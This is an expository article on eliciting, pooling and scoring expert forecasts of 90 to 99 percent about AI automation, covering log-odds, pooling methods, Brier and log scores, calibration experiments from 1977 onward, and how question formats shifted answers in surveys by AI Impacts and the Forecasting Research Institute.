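# Eliciting, pooling and scoring expert forecasts of 90 to 99 percent on AI automation

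## Probabilities, odds and log-odds above 90 percent

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a field for the probabilities of things nobody can yet observe. In artificial intelligence, the usual question is whether a system will be able to do some task by some date. An organiser collects answers from several experts, pools them (combines them into one figure) and, after the date has passed, scores each forecast against what happened. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed 53 studies in *Aggregating predictions from experts* and found that organisers use expert judgement mostly where data are sparse or change quickly.

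Suppose one expert gives a 90 percent chance that AI will reach a milestone in time, and another gives 99 percent. The forecasts are only nine percentage points apart, but the first expert sees a 10 percent chance of failure, ten times the second's 1 percent. Anyone preparing for failure or combining the two forecasts needs a scale that shows this difference.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1−p). A probability of 0.90 gives odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). They equal zero at 50 percent, rise without limit as the probability approaches 100 percent, and fall without limit as it approaches zero.

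| Probability | Chance of failure | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 0.97 | 3 in 100 | about 32 to 1 | 3.48 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

Log-odds are symmetric around 50 percent. A forecast of 3 percent has log-odds of −3.48, compared with 3.48 for 97 percent. Giving an event a 3 percent chance is the same as giving a 97 percent chance that it won't happen, so an expert who gives an AI milestone 1 percent is as certain as one who gives it 99 percent.

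Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by 11 and adds 2.40 to the log-odds. The same step from 50 percent leads to odds of 11 to 1, which is a probability of 91.7 percent. Two experts who forecast 90 and 99 percent are therefore as far apart in log-odds as two who forecast 50 and 92 percent. Going from 50 to 59 percent, also a nine-point difference, adds only 0.36 to the log-odds.

Log-odds are preferable because they measure evidence. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new information, becomes addition on this scale. The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event is going to happen divided by its probability if not. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that one person in 1,000 has, and a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people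 with the disease as in people without it. A positive result raises the probability from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent, which looks like almost nothing. In log-odds it is a gain of 2.30, and the same result would raise a probability of 50 percent to 91, or 90 percent to 98.9. An expert who moves from 90 to 99 percent on an AI milestone should have seen evidence that is 11 times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it is not.

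### When the gap changes a decision

For many purposes 90 and 99 percent are interchangeable, but the difference matters when a precaution is worth its cost at a 10 percent chance of failure and not at a 1 percent chance. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out the model that weather forecasters use for this decision. A precaution costs C and prevents a loss L. If the bad event has probability q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so the precaution is worth taking whenever q is larger than C/L.

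Suppose a company expects an AI system to run its customer support from next year. It can keep its human team on contract as a fallback for $500,000. If it lets the team go and the system isn't ready, it loses $10 million, so the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 0.05. At a 10 percent chance of failure, the expected loss is $1 million and the company should pay for the fallback. At 1 percent, the expected loss is $100,000 and it should not. A company with a ratio of 0.30 would skip the fallback at either probability.

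Real cost-loss ratios often fall in the range where the two experts' forecasts lead to different decisions. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists and 0.01 to 0.12 for the fuel loading of aircraft. His estimate for winter road gritting, 0.125, is just outside the range. The model assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average expense. A company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt should buy the fallback even when the chance of failure is well below 5 percent.

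### Calibration

The threshold rule works only if a stated 10 percent means one time in ten. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts at 95 percent, about 95 of the events should happen. If only 85 happen, the forecaster is overconfident, since the stated odds were 19 to 1 and the observed odds were less than 6 to 1. If all 100 happen, the forecaster may be underconfident. The UK Met Office explains its rain forecasts in the same way, in a passage that *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reprints. Over many days with an 80 percent forecast, it should rain on about 80 percent of them.

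If 100 events are independent and each has a true probability of 95 percent, the number of misses will average five but vary by luck, falling between two and eight roughly 90 percent of the time. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends checking results against a band like this, which holds 90 percent of the results a calibrated forecaster would produce, before blaming a deviation on the forecaster.

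Checking calibration takes far more forecasts as probabilities approach certainty. If an expert says 99 percent about ten independent events that each have a 90 percent chance, all ten will still happen about 35 percent of the time, leaving the expert with a perfect record. Calibration is even harder to check on AI questions because they are seldom independent. If a shared cause such as a chip shortage slows progress, many confident forecasts will miss together, so 100 AI forecasts may amount to only a handful of separate tests.

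A forecaster can also be calibrated without distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones. Suppose half of a set of events each have a 99 percent chance of happening and the other half 91 percent. A forecaster who says 95 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are less likely. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, and hold that forecasters should be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

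### Three ways to pool

An organiser with several answers to one question usually reports a single number. The table gives the three basic methods for combining probabilities p₁ to pₙ from n experts, and the result of each for the pair at 0.90 and 0.99.

| Pool | How to compute it | Result for 0.90 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 0.945 |
| Median | the middle value in order of size; with an even number of experts, halfway between the middle two | 0.945 |
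| Log-odds pool | M = the mean of the n values ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)); the pool is 1/(1 + e^(−M)) | 0.968 |

The log-odds pool is the geometric mean of the odds. If two experts forecast 90 and 99 percent, their odds are 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 99 and taking the square root gives pooled odds of 29.8 to 1, or a probability of 0.968. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.945, or odds of only about 17 to 1. In the literature, this average is also called the linear pool, equal weighting and, as McAndrew and colleagues found, "50-50 weighting".

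The 2.3-point difference between the methods changes the support company's decision. Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives a 5.5 percent chance of failure, while pooling their log-odds gives 3.2 percent. The company's threshold for paying for the fallback was 5 percent, so it should pay under the first method but not the second.

The right method depends on why the experts differ. Neyman argues for the log-odds pool with an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04 percent, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. The other expert does the same for the second bed. Together they know that the monster is almost surely under the third. The average gives the third bed 49.98 percent, the same as each expert did alone, while the log-odds pool gives it 94.6 percent. A very low probability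 often reflects something the expert has seen, and averaging loses most of that information.

Another argument for pooling log-odds is that the result is the same whether the organiser pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that is nine times as likely if AI is going to miss the milestone as if it is going to reach it. Their odds fall from 9 and 99 to 1 and 11. Pooling log-odds gives 76.8 percent in either order. Averaging the probabilities gives 70.8 percent if the organiser averages the revised forecasts, but 65.6 percent if the organiser averages the original forecasts and then revises the result.

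Averaging the probabilities makes sense if each expert has a different theory of how AI progress works, exactly one theory is correct, and nobody can tell which. The chance of failure is then equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent, which averages to 5.5 percent. On this view, neither expert's confidence is evidence against the other's theory.

The log-odds pool is also sensitive to extreme answers. If the second expert says 99.99 percent instead of 99, the average barely moves, from 94.5 to 95.0, but the log-odds pool jumps from 96.8 to 99.7, so one careless answer can nearly erase a colleague's one-in-ten doubt. An answer of exactly 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so the organiser has to replace it with something smaller before pooling. The median avoids these problems. For experts at 90, 95 and 99 percent it is 95, and it stays at 95 if the last one says 99.99, even if that expert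 has an excellent reason for the higher figure. Some organisers extremize, which means making the pooled forecast more extreme by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above 1. McAndrew and colleagues found no consensus on the best way to combine forecasts.

### Two scores, and what makes a score proper

Scoring starts once a question resolves, meaning someone decides, under rules written beforehand, whether the event happened. The outcome y is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines the two most common scores as penalties, so lower is better.

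The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.90 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.105 or 2.303. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log score has no upper limit, so they penalize wrong forecasts near certainty very differently. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, and Neyman sums the squared gaps over both outcomes, which doubles every Brier score.

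A simpler penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, which McAndrew and colleagues list among the measures that studies of expert panels have used. But it rewards experts for overstating their confidence. An expert who believes 90 percent has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for reporting 90 percent, and only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for reporting 100 percent. A panel scored this way would mostly report 0 or 100 percent.

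A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the report, so the best choice is p = q. A forecaster who believes 90 percent expects a penalty of 0.09 from reporting 90 percent and 0.10 from reporting 100 percent. Under the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also lowest at p = q. Reporting 100 percent then has an infinite expected penalty for anyone who believes less than 100 percent.

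A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts when forecasters want the lowest expected penalty. A contest that pays only the winner encourages them to maximize their chance of finishing first instead. In a large field, an entrant who believes an event is 90 percent likely may improve that chance by reporting 99 percent.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two strictly proper scores can also rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how many questions resolve. Gneiting and Raftery relate the choice of score to decisions like the support company's. The Brier score gives equal weight to every cost-loss ratio between 0 and 1, while the log score gives extra weight to ratios close to 0 or 1. An organiser whose audience must decide whether to insure against a failure with a 1 percent chance therefore has a reason to prefer the log score.

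Neither score is useful until the question resolves, and expert panels often forecast events too far off to check. Only 22 of the 53 studies that McAndrew and colleagues reviewed evaluated their forecasts with a formal measure, and none used the log score.

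## Experiments on people who said they were certain (1977)

Scoring a forecast about AI can take years. Psychologists avoid the wait by asking questions that already have answers and comparing people's stated confidence with how often they are right. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used this method to find out how often people are wrong when they say they are certain. *Knowing with Certainty* (1977) reports their four experiments on paid volunteers recruited through the University of Oregon's student newspaper.

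### The four experiments

Experiment 1 put general-knowledge questions in four formats. Some volunteers wrote their own answer to a question such as what absinthe is, then gave the probability that they were right. Others gave the probability that a single statement was true, for example that absinthe is a precious stone. A third group chose between two answers and gave a probability from 50 to 100 percent for their choice. A fourth gave a probability from 0 to 100 percent for one of two answers, which the experimenters had picked. All four groups were overconfident. Depending on the format, 72 to 83 percent of the answers rated at 100 percent were right. In the groups that could go down to zero, 20 to 30 percent of the answers rated at zero were true.

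The probability scale might partly explain the overconfidence, because a person who is 98 percent sure and another who is 99.99 percent sure may both write 100. For Experiment 2 the psychologists therefore asked for odds, which have no upper limit. Sixty-six volunteers looked at 106 pairs of causes of death, chose the one in each pair that killed more Americans, and wrote down the odds that they had chosen correctly. They gave odds of 1,000 to 1 or more for nearly a quarter of the 6,996 answers. Odds of 1,000,000 to 1 imply one mistake in a million, but the volunteers were right only 90 percent of the time at those odds. They were right 81 percent of the time at 1,000 to 1 and 73 percent of the time at 100 to 1.

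The earlier volunteers may not have understood odds, so in Experiment 3 new volunteers first heard a lecture on how odds relate to probabilities and what it means to be well calibrated. They then judged causes of death. Experiment 4 went back to general-knowledge questions and ended with an offer to bet.

The bet covered every answer to which a volunteer had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. The volunteer would pay $1 for each wrong answer. For each answer, right or wrong, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red, and pay the volunteer $1 if the chip was red. A red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average, and answers at more than 50 to 1 should be wrong less often than that, so the game favours anyone whose odds are accurate. Most of the volunteers agreed to play. But only 80 percent of their answers at 100 to 1 were right, so each of those answers would have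 cost them 20 cents on average and earned them 2.

| Experiment | Task | Right at 100 to 1 | Right at 1,000,000 to 1 | Rise in actual odds for each tenfold rise in stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Causes of death | 73% | 90% | 1.35-fold |
| 3 | Causes of death, after the lecture | 87% | 96% | 1.38-fold |
| 4 | General knowledge | 80% | 94% | 1.41-fold |

### What a tenfold rise in odds was worth

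The last column is calculated from the two before it. In Experiment 2, being right 73 percent of the time means actual odds of 0.73/0.27, or 2.7 to 1, and being right 90 percent of the time means 9 to 1. The actual odds rose by a factor of 3.33 while the volunteers' stated odds rose by a factor of 10,000, or four tenfold steps. The fourth root of 3.33 is 1.35, so the actual odds rose by an average factor of 1.35 for each tenfold rise in stated odds. In natural log-odds, the stated rise was 9.21 and the actual rise was 1.20, or 13 percent as much.

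The factor is a rough estimate. Only 157 answers had odds of exactly 1,000,000 to 1, and allowing for chance alone, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.6. The lecture helped at every level of odds in the table but hardly changed the factor. When volunteers stated odds ten times higher, they were still only slightly more likely to be right.

The relationship also holds at lower odds, where most AI forecasts are. Dividing 2.7, the actual odds for answers at 100 to 1, by 1.35 predicts actual odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent, for answers at 10 to 1, and the volunteers were right on 66 percent of those. Odds of 10 and 100 to 1 are very close to probabilities of 90 and 99 percent, so the step from 90 to 99 percent, which should multiply the odds by 11, raised accuracy by only seven percentage points. The volunteers' numbers were more informative between even odds and 10 to 1, where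 accuracy rose from 53 to 66 percent, a gain in log-odds 24 percent as large as they claimed.

Proper scoring rules penalize this overconfidence heavily. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 and is right 73 percent of the time has an average Brier score of 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent to everything. Their average log score is 1.25, against 0.69 for always answering 50 percent. For the answers at 1,000,000 to 1, the average Brier score is 0.10, much better than always answering 50 percent, but the average log score is 1.38, about twice as bad.

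### Trick questions and hard questions

The choice of questions could have produced some of this overconfidence. Someone who judges by news coverage may be sure that homicide kills more Americans than suicide, when suicide kills more. If an experimenter includes many pairs like that, the volunteers will look overconfident even if their way of judging works well for most causes of death. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, had already warned of deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. In the 1977 paper, Fischhoff and his colleagues found that the extreme errors were not due to a few people or a few questions.

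Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, tested the objection. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On general knowledge, their average confidence was 66.7 percent and they got 52.9 percent right, an overconfidence of 13.8 points. On the cities, their average confidence was 70.8 percent and they got 71.7 percent right, so they were not overconfident on average.

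To see whether the subject matter explained the difference, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones. The overconfidence came back. Their explanation is that people rely on clues they have learned from experience. For example, when only one of two West German cities had a football team in the top league, that city was larger 91 percent of the time. A student who uses that clue and says 91 percent will be well calibrated on random pairs, but overconfident on pairs selected to include more exceptions.

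Using random pairs removed the students' average overconfidence, but they were still right on only 90.8 percent of the answers they called 100 percent certain, compared with 72.4 percent on general knowledge. They seem to have been partly aware of this. At the end, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked them what share of their "100 percent" answers, over both sets of questions, they thought were right. They estimated 93.0 percent, and the true figure was 88.8 percent.

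People also tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Critics of the city experiment replied that random questions had simply been easier. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 95 sets of selected questions with 35 sets that researchers had drawn at random. Average confidence was 73 percent in both groups, but people got 64 percent of the selected questions right and 72 percent of the random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. Among hard sets matched for difficulty, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones, so selection mattered even at equal difficulty.

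Juslin and colleagues also argue that most of the hard-easy effect comes from arithmetic. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers, so when people happen to do badly on a set of questions, the questions will look hard and the people will look overconfident. Random errors in reporting add to this. Reports can't exceed 100 percent, and these errors lead some people who are less sure to write 100 percent. Answers at 100 percent will then be right less than 100 percent of the time, even if people's private beliefs are unbiased. Juslin and colleagues estimate that the typical error is about 14 percentage points.

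For someone using the forecasts, how much to discount them matters more than the cause of the overconfidence. A stated 99 percent that is partly the result of a slip still deserves less than 99 percent confidence. The organiser of an AI panel can't remove the problem by sampling questions at random, because no list of all future AI milestones exists to draw from. Organisers choose questions whose answers seem open, so a panel's questions resemble the selected sets more than the random ones.

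### From trivia to forecasts

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners both factual questions, whose answers could be looked up, and questions about future events. Most judged whether a statement about current affairs was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others forecast events, such as a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of 2022. The officials were about equally overconfident on both kinds of question, and it made no real difference whether they answered in numbers or in words like "almost certain".

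Statements that the officials rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The two ratings differ by 4.39 in log-odds, but the observed frequencies differ by 1.04, or 24 percent as much. The share was the same for the Oregon volunteers between even odds and 10 to 1, almost fifty years earlier and on a different subject.

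These were quick survey answers, which Friedman presents as a measure of intuition. People who work harder at a forecast do better. In the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which more than 2,000 volunteers predicted world events, outcomes that individuals put at 95 percent happened about 85 percent of the time. If their 50 percent forecasts were accurate, the actual log-odds were 59 percent of those they claimed. Pooled tournament forecasts can instead be underconfident. Friedman also cites Mandel and Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. The analysts wrote those forecasts as part of their job, which may be why they were so much more careful than the officials in the survey.

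The largest body of evidence on professionals is older. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected over almost 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that for each question an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for instance that a government would lose ground, keep its position or gain at the next election. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, puts the total at 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. About 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of the events they called sure things did not.

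The ten-point scale was coarse, so an expert who believed an event had a 3 percent chance had to choose between 0 and 10 percent. Rounding explains only part of the result, though. If "little or no chance" meant zero points, and the experts rounded to the nearest point, they were claiming a probability below 5 percent. Such events should happen less than one time in 20, but these happened about one time in seven. When the experts called an event certain, they were right 73 percent of the time, which happens to be the Oregon volunteers' figure at odds of 100 to 1.

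Both Tetlock's experts and Friedman's officials did worse when they were confident that something was true or would happen than when they were confident of the opposite. On an AI panel, a forecast of 97 percent may therefore need a larger correction than one of 3 percent. But which kind of forecast does worse depends on how often the events in a set of questions happen. If most of the AI milestones in a set arrived on time, confident "no" forecasts would fail more often.

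Tetlock's 2005 study found that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields and often failed to beat a simple extrapolation of base rates, meaning how often such events had happened before. Accuracy also fell as the horizon lengthened from one year to three and five. The study has a reputation for showing that experts are useless, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it never showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. When Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of changes up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

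### People who find out the next day

Lichtenstein and colleagues singled out weather forecasters as well calibrated. These forecasters state a probability of rain every day and learn the next day whether it rained. The same review reported that when people gave ranges for unknown quantities that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time, the ranges missed it 20 to 50 percent of the time. Experts give this kind of range when they are asked for the earliest and latest plausible year of an AI milestone.

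Bridge gives similar evidence. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), Gideon Keren asked players to estimate the probability that one side would take at least as many tricks as it had promised. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, and amateurs were overconfident. An expert has played thousands of hands and learned the result of each within minutes.

Feedback is not always enough to correct optimism. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their scores in each session and saw the results afterwards. They remembered their past results without bias and knew how good they were relative to others, yet they kept predicting better scores than they got. Unlike Keren's experts, who were judging a hand of cards, these players were judging themselves and may have been predicting what they hoped for. A researcher who forecasts when AI will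 automate a task while working on the system meant to do it is somewhat like these players.

Training can partly replace experience. In Friedman's study, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. The evidence for simple warnings is much weaker. Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of their students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, and offered a prize for the best performance to half of them. The warning had no effect, and students who were offered the prize but not warned became more confident without getting more answers right.

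### Where experts on AI automation fit

Weather forecasters answer the same question hundreds of times a year and soon learn the result, which sets them apart from Tetlock's experts, who also knew their subject well. An expert on AI automation might be asked whether a system will do most of a bookkeeper's work by 2030, wait years for the answer, and never face that question again. Such experts know far more about their subject than the Oregon volunteers knew about causes of death, and will usually think for longer than Friedman's officials did. But Tetlock and colleagues expect expertise to improve forecasts only as far as experts get feedback on their accuracy. In that respect, experts on AI automation are most like the political experts of 2005, and their forecasts often look further ahead.

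Some AI researchers get better practice, closer to a weather forecaster's, because they regularly forecast benchmark scores a few months ahead and keep a record. That record would be good evidence for a researcher's 99 percent forecast about next quarter's scores, but weaker evidence for a 99 percent forecast about the labour market in 2035.

The support company from the previous section should keep its human team as a fallback if the chance of failure is above 5 percent. If near-certain forecasts about AI are wrong as often as the ones Tetlock's experts called sure things, that chance is 27 percent. If they are wrong only as often as the students' "100 percent" answers on randomly chosen cities, it is 9 percent. In both cases the company should keep the team, even if its expert gives the AI a 99 percent chance of working. Nobody has yet scored enough near-certain forecasts about AI automation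 to know how often they are wrong, so an expert who wants the company to act on a 99 percent forecast needs to show a record of being right that often.

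## Surveys in which the question format changed the answer

The numbers experts give depend partly on the question format. In 1977, volunteers in Oregon could give odds of 1,000,000 to 1 only because the experimenters had switched from percentages to odds. Organisers of AI surveys also choose between percentages and odds, tasks and jobs, or dates and probabilities. In one survey, answers differed by a factor of about a million between formats.

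### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked educated members of the public about extinction in two formats, percentages and "1 in X" odds. Commenters on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that the public's estimates were six orders of magnitude lower in the odds format. The institute also ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters and experts on dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. According to the announcement, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent.

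Reducing a 1 percent forecast by a factor of a million gives 1 in 100 million. That is a change of 13.8 in log-odds, nearly six times the change from 90 to 99 percent. The gap between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters, one of the main findings, is only 1.84 in log-odds.

One explanation is that people associate the two formats with different kinds of events. They see percentages in election forecasts, where most numbers lie between 5 and 95, and odds in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may answer 1 percent when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds. A commenter added that 0.1 percent feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, though they are the same number.

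The other explanation is that the odds version came with examples of very unlikely events, which may have pulled the answers down. Another commenter suggested separating the effects of format and examples by giving one group percentages with rare examples, such as a 0.0003 percent lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and another group odds with everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for a die. If the first group gave lower estimates, the examples would matter more than the units. Without that test, the millionfold difference reflects the combined effect of the odds format and its examples.

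It is also unclear how much the effect applies to experts. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the staff were surprised by its size but thought the format had affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would be enormous. If the odds format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 2 percent would become 1 in 50,000.

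The odds format was associated with very extreme answers in both 1977 and 2022. The psychologists could check the 1977 answers and found the odds far too high, but nobody can check an extinction forecast yet. An organiser who asks about AI automation only in odds should expect more forecasts above 99 percent, and can't assume that the extra certainty reflects extra evidence.

### All tasks and all occupations

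AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round, in which 2,778 respondents answered questions about the automation of human work framed in two ways. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, respondents were to ignore advantages that come only from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to judge whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

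| Milestone | 10 percent chance by (2023 survey) | 50 percent chance by (2023 survey) | 50 percent chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all tasks | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do all occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The milestone for occupations therefore can't come later than the one for tasks, but the surveyed researchers put it 69 years later. Their near-certain forecasts also differed. They were 90 percent sure that machines would not be able to do all tasks by 2027, and just as sure that machines would not be able to do all occupations by 2037.

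The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do all tasks by 2047. For all occupations, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a 20 percent chance by 2079, so the figure for 2047 must be lower. The same survey therefore implies that the chance of AI *not* being able to do all human work by 2047 is 50 percent if the question is about tasks, and more than 80 percent if it is about occupations.

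Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, writes that the contrast "makes no sense". 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully about the questions, or may have pictured a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, although the instruction about jury members should have ruled that out. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations version first asked them to consider the automation of particular jobs. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that "all tasks" does not. The organisers don't know which difference produced the gap.

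Some changes of wording had much smaller effects. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four questions about whether advanced AI could lead to human extinction or something similar. Each respondent answered two of them. In 2023 the median was 5 percent on three questions and 10 percent on the fourth. That gap is 0.75 in log-odds, which is large enough to matter for a decision but far smaller than the public's shift of 13.8. The four questions differed in ways such as whether they set a time limit, but all asked for percentages.

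### Years for a probability, or probabilities for a year

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer it asked for. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as earlier rounds. Half the respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of doing all tasks. The other half gave the probability that machines would do so within 10, 20 and 40 years. Researchers who give probabilities for fixed years tend to put automation later than those who name the years, which suggests that they don't all have a settled forecast in mind.

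The formats also differ in what they reveal about forecasts near certainty. A researcher who thinks that automation will take at least 60 years can answer the probability version with three low numbers, and the organiser never learns the year by which that researcher is 90 percent sure it will have happened. The date version requires the researcher to give that year. Neither version elicits a year for 99 percent.

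To combine the answers, AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. A gamma curve rises from zero towards 100 percent, and two numbers determine its shape, so an analyst can fit one to a few answers and read off the probability for any year. The 99 percent year therefore depends on the family of curves the analyst picked. For example, if a researcher says 50 percent in 20 years and 90 percent in 40, a gamma curve through both points reaches 99 percent after about 63 years, while a lognormal curve, another common choice, takes about 70.

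Taking the mean of the curves averages the probabilities for each year, which keeps the pooled forecast away from 0 and 100 percent. If a fifth of the respondents see almost no chance of full automation by 2100, the pooled probability for that year can't rise much above 80 percent, even if everyone else is certain.

In December 2024 the project surveyed another 1,580 researchers, and in September 2026 it published the results as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. That forecast already looks far too late, since AI seems to have solved such a problem in September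 2026, according to Todd.

If that solution is correct, how badly the researchers did depends on the shape of their probability curve, which the median date doesn't show. A gamma curve with its midpoint in 2054 could rise steadily from the start, giving the event about a 4 percent chance of happening by September 2026. It could also stay nearly flat for years and then rise, like the curve in the last example, giving the event about a 0.06 percent chance. Forecasters with these two curves would both have said 2054, but one would have been 96 percent sure that AI would not solve such a problem within 21 months, and the other 99.94 percent sure. Their log scores would be 3.2 and 7.4.

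AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the project's surveys, recommends reporting two points instead of reducing the results to a median year. These are a 20 percent chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Two points show the researchers' uncertainty better than a median does, but they still stop well short of the 90 to 99 percent range, so an organiser who wants forecasts in that range has to ask for them.

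### A share of the panel, reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. One of its first questions described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. The average expert's estimate was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

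Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. Another writer there, titotal, set out in detail why it mattered. The argument compares three questions that sound alike:

1. What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
2. What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer in 2030?
3. What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid" in 2030?

The institute asked the third question, but described it in a footnote as the second and reported the result in the main text as an answer to the first.

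Suppose a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. The panelist expects a 90 percent chance that the panel will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36 percent, which is 13 points higher than the panelist's forecast of rapid progress itself. The two numbers would agree only if the panelist had complete faith in the panel or expected its errors to cancel out. If the panelist instead expected the panel to be wrong 10 percent of the time in either direction, the chance of a "rapid" verdict would be 28 percent.

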